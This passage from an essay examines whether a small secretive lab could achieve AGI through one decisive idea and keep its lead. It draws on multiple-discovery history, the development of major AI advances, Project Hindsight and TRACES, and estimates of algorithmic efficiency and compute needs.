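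Christiano also doubts that companies can keep their discoveries to themselves. He told Patel that if a developer built a very powerful system and then delayed its release for safety reasons, someone might well steal the system or the techniques behind it. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, infers that a company could find it very hard to slow down even after discovering that its systems were dangerous. Christiano wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect those algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of this work, "I think they should stop that right now."

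Anyone hoping to build AGI safely in private has to explain how they would keep the decisive idea from leaking. An idea is harder to protect than a model's weights, because an employee can simply remember it, whereas stealing weights requires copying a huge file.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun agrees with Byrnes that language models lack something essential, but he does not expect a small group to supply it alone. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that AGI was "not going to be an event" in which somebody discovers the secret and then turns on a machine that has it. He expected gradual progress on several problems, including learning how the world works from video, remembering, and planning, and thought that combining the solutions would take at least a decade.

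LeCun thinks no single laboratory has all the good ideas, so research moves fastest when laboratories exchange them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, he wrote on Threads that the company had built its new ideas on other people's published work and that everyone could now benefit from the result. He called this "the power of open research and open source."

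This is a good argument that an open community will make more progress than any single laboratory, but not that an open laboratory will finish first. A secretive laboratory can read everything the others publish without publishing anything itself, so it only has to find whatever is still missing. If ten ideas are missing, LeCun is probably right that no small group will find them all. But a small group might find a single missing idea, and its advantage would then depend on how long it could keep that idea secret.

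### A secret that others found again

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. Until the 1970s, cryptographers generally assumed that the two parties had to share a secret key beforehand.

James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. He had no mathematical function to make this work, so his idea had no practical use. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it in an evening. His method relied on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. GCHQ told its American counterpart,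 the NSA, and kept the work secret from everyone else until December 1997.

Outside researchers had rediscovered all of it long before that. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, devised a way for strangers to agree on a secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976, almost seven years after Ellis's report. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks in the spring of 1977, about three and a half years after he did.

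GCHQ had the decisive idea first but seems to have gained almost nothing from it. The computers of the time were slow, and neither agency appears to have made much use of the discovery while it was secret. Its major effects, such as safe payments over the internet, came from the published version.

Public-key cryptography is most valuable when strangers everywhere use the same system, so keeping it secret destroyed most of its value. A better learning method would be valuable even to a laboratory that used it alone, so the cryptography case is less reassuring about AI than it looks.

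Another discovery from the same field stayed secret longer and did have practical effects. By 1974, researchers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They designed the Data Encryption Standard to resist it and kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Banks around the world came to use the standard. Eli Biham and Shamir published the method in 1990, after about sixteen years of secrecy, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that his colleagues had known about it all along. From 1977, when the American government adopted the standard, until 1990, people relied on a cipher whose design reflected an idea unknown to the public.

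An AI company would probably struggle to match either record. Very few people outside government worked on cryptography in 1970, whereas there are many AI researchers, and they often move between competitors. Rivals reproduced the main abilities of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months.

### How often people make the same discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton thought cases like GCHQ's were normal. His 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, describes a study with Elinor Barber of 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Two people had made 179 of them, three had made 51, and four or more had made the rest. Merton argued that all discoveries are multiples in principle, and that many look unique only because other researchers drop the problem once someone has published the answer. GCHQ's case is a rare test of this claim because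 GCHQ kept its answer secret, and other researchers kept working on the problem until they solved it too.

Merton's list can't tell anyone how common multiple discovery is, since it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. The psychologist Dean Simonton later showed that counts like these are roughly what chance would produce. Suppose the number of people who find a given idea follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, with an average of μ. The ratio of threefold to twofold discoveries should then be μ/3. Merton's figures give 51/179, or about 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. With that average, people would never find about 43 per cent of the available ideas, and about 63 per cent of the ideas they did find would have only one discoverer. The same data that seem to show that discovery is inevitable are compatible with most discoveries happening once. (The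 calculation makes no allowance for researchers who gave up after someone else published, so it probably overstates how many ideas only one person could have found.)

Nor does Merton's argument say how long the second discovery will take. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other biologists arrived at them again only around 1900. For a laboratory with a secret, the delay is what matters. If n rival groups each have a chance r of finding the idea in a given year, the average wait before one of them does is about

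1/(n × r) years

If thirty other groups each had a 5 per cent chance per year of finding the same idea, it would take about eight months for one of them to find it. In that time, a team of ten could do nearly seven person-years of work. Byrnes's estimate of the work needed ranges from zero to thirty person-years. At the low end, the team would finish before another group found the idea. At the high end, it would need three years, and another group would almost certainly have found the idea by then.

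These figures are only illustrative, and the number of rivals may be much smaller than it seems, because groups that believe language models will be enough are not really looking for the alternative. Theft, a departing employee, or the kind of public demonstration that Sutskever expects to set rivals searching could shorten the wait.

### What would bear on each premise

Byrnes's four premises are all empirical, and so is the further assumption that the team could keep its lead. There is already good evidence for the first premise, but the others depend mostly on events that have not happened yet.

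| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A much better learning method exists | People learn new subjects from little data | Proof that the brain uses vastly more computation than current estimates suggest |
| Language models are not on the way to it | Larger models get better at familiar tasks but no better at learning unfamiliar jobs | A language model learns an unfamiliar job from about as much practice as a person needs |
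| A small team could find it | A small group finds a method that learns efficiently in several fields, after larger companies missed it | The important steps keep requiring experiments that only large companies can afford |
| It would then need little more work or computation | A new method goes from toy problems to expert work within a few person-years, on modest hardware | Many partial versions appear, each useful enough to sell |
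| The team could keep its lead | Rivals take years to reproduce a method whose results they have seen | Rivals rediscover or steal such methods within months |

The fourth premise is the hardest to check in time. If Byrnes is right, outsiders will see almost nothing until the system is very capable. The team itself could learn more by recording how much each change improves the system and how much data the system needs for each new skill. Regulators or other researchers could use those measurements only if the team gave them access while the system still looked useless.

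## How the main advances in AI were made

Nobody has yet made the advance that would lead to AGI, but the advances behind today's systems can show where decisive ideas came from, whether a product prompted them, and how long the public waited to benefit. In the nine cases below, "wide use" means the first product or service that did something for millions of people, even if they didn't know it used a neural network.

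### From backpropagation to AlexNet

To reduce a neural network's error, E, training needs the slope ∂E/∂w for each weight w, which is how quickly the error changes as that weight changes. It then makes a small correction, with a small number η setting the size of the step:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Backpropagation finds the slope of the error with respect to every weight, using one run forwards through the network and one pass backwards. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to reuse each layer's result in the layer before it. Nudging one weight at a time and running the network again would also give the slopes, but a million weights would take a million runs.

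David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams of the University of California, San Diego, and Geoffrey Hinton of Carnegie Mellon published a paper on backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, in *Nature* in October 1986. They wanted to show that a network could form its own internal representation of what it was learning, and had no product in mind. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, had already described the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had worked out a version of the method in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but the 1986 paper added a convincing demonstration.

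In one of its examples, a network with about 600 connections went through 100 facts about two family trees 1,500 times. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per connection per example, two on the way forwards and four on the way back, which gives

6 × 600 × 100 × 1,500 ≈ 5 × 10⁸ operations

A phone could now do this in less than a second.

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so if it can detect a pen stroke in one corner, it can detect that stroke anywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, had designed such a network by 1980. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, trained one with backpropagation on 7,291 handwritten digits from American mail. Training took three days on a workstation and roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ operations.

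LeCun's group had a practical use for its neural networks in mind from early on. Later versions read the amounts on bank cheques, and NCR, which AT&T then owned, put them into commercial machines around 1996. Two years later the group reported that the system was reading several million cheques a day. Yet this success did little to advance the research. AT&T broke itself up in 1996, LeCun turned to image compression, and most of the field lost interest in neural networks for about a decade, even though a product with a large market had shown that the method worked.

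Long short-term memory (LSTM) let recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, learn from inputs many steps back. In earlier recurrent networks, the error signal used in training was multiplied by some factor at each step back through the sequence. If the factor was 0.9, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of the signal was left after a hundred steps, which was too little to learn from. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. In 1997 he and his former supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published a network whose memory cells carry a value forward with a factor of 1, while learned gates control what enters and leaves. They tested it on small artificial puzzles.

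Google began using LSTMs to transcribe speech in 2015, eighteen years after they were published. Lack of computing power explains much of the wait. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) estimates that Google's 2016 translation system, which was built from LSTMs, took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations to train for English to French alone.

AlexNet was a convolutional network with 60 million parameters. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built it at the University of Toronto in 2012 and trained it to sort photographs into a thousand categories, using 1.2 million labeled examples from the ImageNet collection. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games and used about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. In that year's ImageNet competition, which allowed five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time and the runner-up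 26.2 per cent.

AlexNet was a research project that no customer had asked for, but it would have been impossible without existing consumer products. Gamers had paid for the development of the chips it ran on, and ordinary people had put the photographs it was trained on online. Google bought the three researchers' company in March 2013, and by May users of its photo service could search their pictures by what was in them.

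AlexNet's success in 2012 came largely from scale, so it fits badly into Sutskever's division of recent AI history. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020, the period AlexNet opened, was an "age of research" and roughly the next five years an "age of scaling". The Toronto group added some useful techniques, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, but the basic design was more than twenty years old. Much of the improvement came from more data, faster chips and very good programming.

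### Attention and the transformer

Early neural translation systems squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers and wrote the translation from that, which worked badly for long sentences. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working at the University of Montreal, let the system look back at the original. Before it writes output word i, it gives each input word j a weight, αᵢⱼ, for how relevant that word is to the choice, as *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains. It then takes a weighted average of the network's internal descriptions of the input words, hⱼ:

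context for word i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" (2014) introduced attention to machine translation, which let a model weigh the relevance of each source word as it produced the translation. The group trained each model for about five days, using on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Translation was a standard academic test, and the group was not selling a translation product. Google added attention to Google Translate about two years later.

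Bahdanau's system was still recurrent, so it couldn't process the hundredth word of a sentence until it had processed the other ninety-nine. A chip that can do thousands of calculations at once spends much of its time waiting. The transformer, which researchers at Google published in June 2017, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. It turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and stacks these into the tables Q, K and V. Then

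Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ gives a score for each pairing of a token's query with a token's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which are used to mix the values. A chip can do all of this for every token at once, so the number of sequential steps within a layer does not grow with the length of the text.

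The larger of the two main versions of the Transformer beat the best earlier systems on a standard test of English-to-German translation by more than two points on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Vaswani and colleagues trained it in three and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Training took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, a fraction of the number used for the best rival systems.

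It is hard to say whether a product prompted the invention of the transformer. The Financial Times' *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution* describes two of the researchers, Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit, talking in a corridor in early 2017 about how to improve machine translation, the technology behind Google Translate. A third, Illia Polosukhin, was working on answering questions typed into Google's search page and needed a model that could respond within milliseconds.

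Uszkoreit had been thinking about attention without recurrence since about 2014. When he and some colleagues got it working on short pieces of text in 2016, the others left to build it into Google's products, while he wanted to find out how far the idea could go. Google's senior managers showed little interest in the project that followed. Google's products paid the researchers' salaries and gave them a problem to solve and a way to test their solution, but also drew away the people who might have pursued the idea sooner. It is therefore fairest to say that the advance came partly from product work.

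Google put transformers into its translation service in 2018 and into search the year after. OpenAI moved faster. Sutskever, then its head of research, suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work on transformers, and the first GPT model appeared a year after the paper that introduced them.

### Human preferences, GPT and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning needs a score to reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a program could learn the score from people. Someone watches two short clips of the system's behavior and picks the better one. A second network learns to give each clip a number, r, that fits these choices:

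probability that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The system then trains to raise r. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers were concerned with safety, since a system that pursues a badly written goal might do harm. No product used the method on a large scale until OpenAI applied it to language models in 2022.

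The first GPT model came out in June 2018. Radford and three colleagues, including Sutskever, trained a transformer with 117 million parameters to predict the next token in about 7,000 books, then adapted it to tasks such as answering questions, with little extra training. OpenAI estimated that training took about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-2 followed in 2019. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for pretraining. They found that the loss fell as a power law, in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used efficiently, so ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent.

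GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, tested that forecast at great expense. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

That is nearly 14,000 times as much as the larger transformer of 2017. Until then, a few graphics cards had been enough to show that each new method worked. The scaling laws are about large models, so a group with two gaming cards could not have discovered them.

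OpenAI had no commercial product until June 2020, when it launched its API with GPT-3. It therefore developed the GPT series up to that point without customers. But its goal was AGI, and from July 2019 it had a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, which presumably hoped to have something to sell.

ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, contained no comparable advance in method. OpenAI took a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and used human preferences to tune it for conversation. The company had already sold access to a similar model, InstructGPT, tuned partly on prompts from customers. ChatGPT let anyone talk to such a model on a free web page. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users two months later.

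ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that public products produce new ideas, but strong evidence that they can affect later AI development. The investment and competition that followed its release led to much larger models and many more researchers.

### o1 and the 130 days

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on average, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that results improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering. It did not publish the algorithm, the training data or the amount of computation. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

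Some of the background to o1 was public. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. Later that year, a group from Stanford and Google trained a model on its own written reasoning that had led to right answers. In November 2023, newspapers reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q* that could solve some mathematics problems. Many people think Q* was the forerunner of o1. OpenAI's account gives too little detail to tell whether customers' needs influenced o1's development.

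DeepSeek demonstrated its own reasoning model 69 days after the o1 preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview, it released a finished model with scores close to o1's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published the same day, describes the method and a version of the model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar method that week.

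A secret in AI could last longer than the 130 days between o1's release and DeepSeek's paper. In February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used. It also had o1 as a hint, which rivals would not get from a laboratory that kept both its results and its method secret. Such a laboratory's lead would also begin when it made the discovery, rather than when it released a product. If the reports about Q* were right, at least fourteen months passed between OpenAI's early results and DeepSeek's paper.

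### The nine cases together

| Advance | Setting | Published? | Did a product prompt it? | Training computation (operations) | Delay before wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (1986) | Universities | Yes | No | 5 × 10⁸ for one example | About 10 years (cheque readers) |
| Convolutional networks (1989) | Bell Labs | Yes | Partly | 6 × 10¹⁰ | About 7 years (cheque readers) |
| LSTM (1997) | University and research institute | Yes | No | Small, no figure given | 18 years (speech transcription) |
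| AlexNet (2012) | University | Yes | No | 5 × 10¹⁷ | About 7 months (photo search) |
| Attention (2014) | University | Yes | No | About 10¹⁸ | 2 years (Google Translate) |
| Transformer (2017) | Google | Yes | Partly | 2 × 10¹⁹ | About 1 year (Google Translate) |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | OpenAI and DeepMind | Yes | No | Small, no figure given | About 5 years (ChatGPT) |
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 and scaling laws (2018–2020) | OpenAI | Mostly | No | 8 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²³ | 2½ years from GPT-3 (ChatGPT) |
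| Reasoning models (2024) | OpenAI | No | Unclear | Not disclosed | None after announcement |

No product clearly prompted any of these nine advances, which counts against the idea that improving what customers already have will be enough. But researchers published eight of the nine, so the list gives little support to the idea of a secret project either. Sutskever's view that the next big idea will come from research fits the record well. His plan to keep the research private has only one precedent on the list, o1, and OpenAI was already selling language models when it developed it.

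The rate of publication looks high partly because the table can't include ideas that companies have kept secret. This hardly matters for 1986, when companies had little reason to hide work on neural networks, but it matters a good deal after March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, design or training data. Some advances from the past three years may belong in the table but be known only inside one company.

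Universities or research institutes produced four of the first five advances and none of the last four. Computing costs are one reason, though the transformer needed only one machine with eight chips, which a well-funded university department could have bought. Another is that Google and OpenAI had hired many of the people who might have made such discoveries at universities.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

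In the 1960s two American government agencies had much the same argument about technology in general. The Defense Department wanted to know what its heavy spending on basic research was producing. Its study, Project Hindsight, covered 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a radar and a transport aircraft. Teams of specialists compared each one with the older system it replaced, listed the new technology in it, and traced that back to "events", meaning novel ideas and the first work to test them. They identified 710 events, none from before the end of the Second World War.

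Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, summarized the results in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly 95 per cent had begun with a recognized military need. Undirected science, which researchers do to understand something without a particular use in mind, accounted for 0.3 per cent, or about two of the 710 events.

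The National Science Foundation, which funds that kind of research, commissioned a reply from a research institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). It traced events back as far as the 1850s. About 70 per cent of these events were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, while about 20 per cent were mission-oriented research and 10 per cent were development.

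An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) gives figures that make it possible to see how much of this disagreement comes from the length of the look-back. By 20 years before an innovation, 70 per cent of the non-mission events in TRACES had already happened, but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. By 10 years before it, the figures were 85 and 62 per cent. Take 100 typical TRACES events and suppose that all the development work came in the last ten years:

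| Look-back | Non-mission | Mission-oriented | Development | Non-mission share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| 20 years | 21 | 12 | 10 | about 48% |
| 10 years | 10–11 | 7–8 | 10 | about 37% |

So looking back over a shorter period cuts the share of undirected research from 70 per cent to less than half, even though the facts are the same. That is still far above 0.3 per cent, so something else must explain most of the gap.

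Hindsight and TRACES probably reached different results mainly because Hindsight counted only what a new weapon had and its predecessor lacked. This excluded everything the two weapons shared, including Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and most of the other science behind them. TRACES chose innovations that had no predecessor, so it excluded nothing in this way. The studies also classified events differently. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, work on a new material or the demonstration of a new concept might count as non-mission research in one and as technology in the other. Both studies gave every event equal weight, so the invention of the transistor, one of Hindsight's few events from basic science, counted for no more than an improvement to a fuse would have.

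Neither agency was neutral. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, an early draft of Hindsight called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small", and the Defense Department softened the wording after the National Science Foundation and the White House science office expressed concern. The article also defends Hindsight's 20-year limit on the grounds that the number of events was already falling well before the teams reached it, so looking back further might not have found many more. This defense is weaker than it seems, because comparing a weapon with a predecessor only 10 to 20 years older would reduce the number of early events anyway.

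The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), found that nearly all the events answered a military need, but only 61 per cent were aimed at a specific system. The most widely used science, such as the work on transistors and inertial guidance, was mostly independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew exactly what problems the engineers faced. This fits AI better than either headline figure, because much of the best work on AI has been done in the same way. In 2018 OpenAI had a mission but no product, and Uszkoreit knew what Google's engineers needed without working to their specifications.

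### Tracing ChatGPT back 2, 5 and 36 years

The same exercise gives three different answers for ChatGPT. The list below is short, and someone else would choose differently, but each item contributed to the version OpenAI released in November 2022.

| Look-back | Advances that this adds | Running total | Prompted by a product | Made at universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Training on program code, InstructGPT, tuning for conversation | 3 | 3 (100%) | 0 |
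| 5 years | GPT-1, GPT-2, human preferences applied to language models, scaling laws, GPT-3 | 8 | 3 (38%) | 0 |
| 36 years | Backpropagation, neural language models (2003), AlexNet, attention, the Adam training algorithm (2014), residual connections (2015), the transformer, learning from human preferences | 16 | 3 or 4 (about 19 or 25%) | 5 (31%) |

Looking back two years, ChatGPT is the work of one company refining its products. Looking back five years, it is the result of a private laboratory's research program, most of which took place before the laboratory had customers. Only the longest period includes university research, and the share of the work driven by products then falls to a quarter or less, depending on how one counts the transformer.

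The five-year figure also depends on how the advances are dated. The transformer and learning from human preferences both date from June 2017, five months too early to count, but their inventors presented both papers at a conference in the first week of December that year. Counting from the presentations gives ten advances instead of eight.

The most useful period to look at depends on the question. A company deciding what to do next year can learn most from the first row, because the older advances are already in textbooks and free to use. The last row is more useful to someone asking whether AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Such an idea may take decades to show its value, so nobody can identify it by looking at current products.

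### Projects that did not lead to general AI

The examples so far are all successes, which makes research without a product look better than it is. Suppose a thousand projects without a product yielded six great advances, while twenty projects tied to products yielded two. Most of the advances would have come from projects without a product, but each project tied to a product would have been far more likely to produce one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but some of the failures are well documented.

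Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He thought machines lacked common sense and that people would have to write it down for them as logical rules, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. He expected Cyc to start learning by reading once it had enough of these rules. By 2017 his team had put in more than a thousand person-years and collected about 24 million rules and assertions. His company sold some specialized applications, but Cyc never became the general learner he had hoped for. Cyc shows that a small group can stick to an unfashionable idea for almost forty years, mostly in private, without achieving the advance it is working toward.

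Japan's Fifth Generation project was larger and much more open. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought the country's main computer companies together to build machines that would use many processors at once to reason by logic and to understand and translate ordinary language. The project lasted ten years and cost about $400 million. Its engineers built working parallel computers, published their research and gave their software away. But by the end of the project, ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few people wanted the specialized ones, which had not come close to understanding language.

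Apple put its voice assistant, Siri, on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014. Hundreds of millions of people used them for years, but neither product grew into a general AI. When Amazon rebuilt Alexa in 2025, it relied partly on language models from Anthropic.

These cases suggest that whether research is done in public or in private matters less than either side of the dispute supposes. Cyc was mostly closed and the Fifth Generation project mostly open, but both depended on people writing down the logic by which a machine should reason. Backpropagation dates from the same few years, but a network trained with it improves with more data and faster chips. Both became vastly cheaper over the next three decades, while the labor needed to write Cyc's rules did not.

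That explanation would have been much harder to give at the time. In 2005, Cyc was in its third decade and LSTM was eight years old with hardly any commercial use. An investor comparing long projects without a general product might reasonably have counted both as failures. SSI is hard to judge for the same reason. It has gone two years without a product or a paper, as one would expect of a laboratory close to a great discovery, but also of one that has found nothing.

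## Whether measured progress comes in large or small steps

In a list of advances, each one counts once, whether it made training fifty times cheaper or only slightly cheaper. To compare their sizes, researchers use effective computation:

effective computation = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency

Physical computation is the number of operations the computers perform. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of operations that the methods of some earlier year would need to achieve what one operation achieves now. Effective computation is the product of the two, so a developer who uses ten times as many operations and a method three times as efficient has thirty times the effective computation.

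### What a tenfold advance is worth

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a standard formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The paper then assumes that each parameter and piece of data becomes more valuable every year, and works out how fast that value had to grow to fit the scores.

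They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which makes methods

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as efficient each year

A tenfold gain takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, so a method ten times as efficient would give the field a little over two years of ordinary progress at once. Reasoning models may have been an advance of about this size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to them was equivalent to an increase of up to tenfold in pretraining computation, although they cost much more to run.

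The 8-month estimate could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold advance could equal anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years of progress. The data end in 2023, before reasoning models, so the estimate doesn't cover them.

Later estimates range more widely. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that Ho and colleagues had credited better methods with some of the gains from bigger computers, because the two arrived together. He thought their estimate of the total gain might be about ten times too high. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 2.1-fold gain a year from their own experiments. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in December 2025 that the computation needed to match an existing model's general abilities might be falling as much as 60-fold a year.

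| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Ordinary progress that a tenfold advance equals |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's correction | About 2.2 times | About 35 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| Scher | Up to 60 times | Just under 7 months |

None of these figures can show that progress was smooth. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant rate of improvement, so their method would produce much the same curve whether progress came in one large jump or a hundred small gains. They also tested whether the rate had changed by letting it differ before and after a chosen year. The difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and they did not consider it strong evidence of a drastic speedup.

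They also estimated that the transformer improved models as much as about 7 times more computation would have, with a range from 3 to 46 times. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, which makes the transformer a large step but a minor part of the whole. They estimated that better methods since 2014 had improved models as much as 22,000 times more computation would have, while physical computation had grown about a millionfold.

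### How the transformer became more valuable

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual methods. They took a small modern transformer, put back older components one at a time, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older LSTM design, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

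They then trained each design at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This happens because the two designs improve at different rates. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^−p for an LSTM and C^−q for a transformer, where C is computation and q is larger than p. The transformer then needs only C/f operations to match an LSTM trained with C, and

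f is proportional to C^(1 − p/q)

In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the transformer's advantage keeps growing with computation, and slightly more than doubles when computation increases tenfold.

They estimate that, at 2023 budgets, moving from LSTMs to transformers was worth 352 times as much computation. Changing how developers divide computation between parameters and data contributed another factor of 3.7. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any increase in computation on more parameters, but two years later DeepMind researchers found that data should grow just as fast, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. All the other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the combined gain to about 3,360 times.

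Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. The transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total (log 352 / log 3,360), and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

The conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and a small error in either exponent would greatly change the figure of 352. Tuning large LSTMs as patiently as developers have tuned transformers might also narrow the gap. They also did no experiments on training data, which may matter more now than it used to. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author argued in September 2026 that most progress in pretraining comes from data, and improving data usually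 takes a lot of incremental work.

The argument about measurement doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer, and companies had only bought about four times as much computation each year, as they did. Efficiency would still have appeared to rise by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an earlier transformer. A single large advance followed by growing budgets can therefore look like years of steady algorithmic progress.

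A large step doesn't have to be a conceptual one. The Chinchilla rule corrected the ratio of model size to training data without changing the training method. The transformer is harder to classify, since attention already existed and the boldest change was removing recurrence. So the evidence that a few changes produced most of the gain supports the view that progress comes in large steps more than it supports the claim that a large step needs a new principle of learning.

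### How much computation the inventors used

If a few changes matter so much, it matters who has the computing power to find them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identifies 36 pretraining methods that developers used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were based on. For each method, Barnett added up the computing operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper. He also recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was, because some methods need many chips at once but only for a short time.

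The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in all, which one H100 chip could in theory do in eleven hours. Testing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, took hardly any operations, but its inventors used hardware with about 600 times the capacity of the transformer team's.

Barnett also found that about half of the 36 innovations needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A small company or a well-funded university department can afford eight H100s, so a small group could have made roughly half of these innovations.

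That probably overstates what a small group could do. Barnett could count only reported experiments, and researchers seldom report failed ones. He also left out the later work of checking that a method still helps in a much larger model. Methods that closed companies keep secret are missing too, and those may have taken more computing power to develop. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully than researchers with plenty.

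The amount of computation also grew about 2.5 times a year among methods that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the median method in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s. That would be too much for most universities, but SSI or another well-funded laboratory without a product could still do it.

Barnett gives all 36 methods equal weight, as Project Hindsight did with its events. Combining his figures with Gundlach and colleagues' shows that the method responsible for most of the measured gain was also among those that took the least computation to develop. But its gain became equivalent to using hundreds of times more computation only when companies spent enormous sums on training. Someone still training small models, with around 10¹⁶ operations, would have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, compared with 32-fold from better chips.

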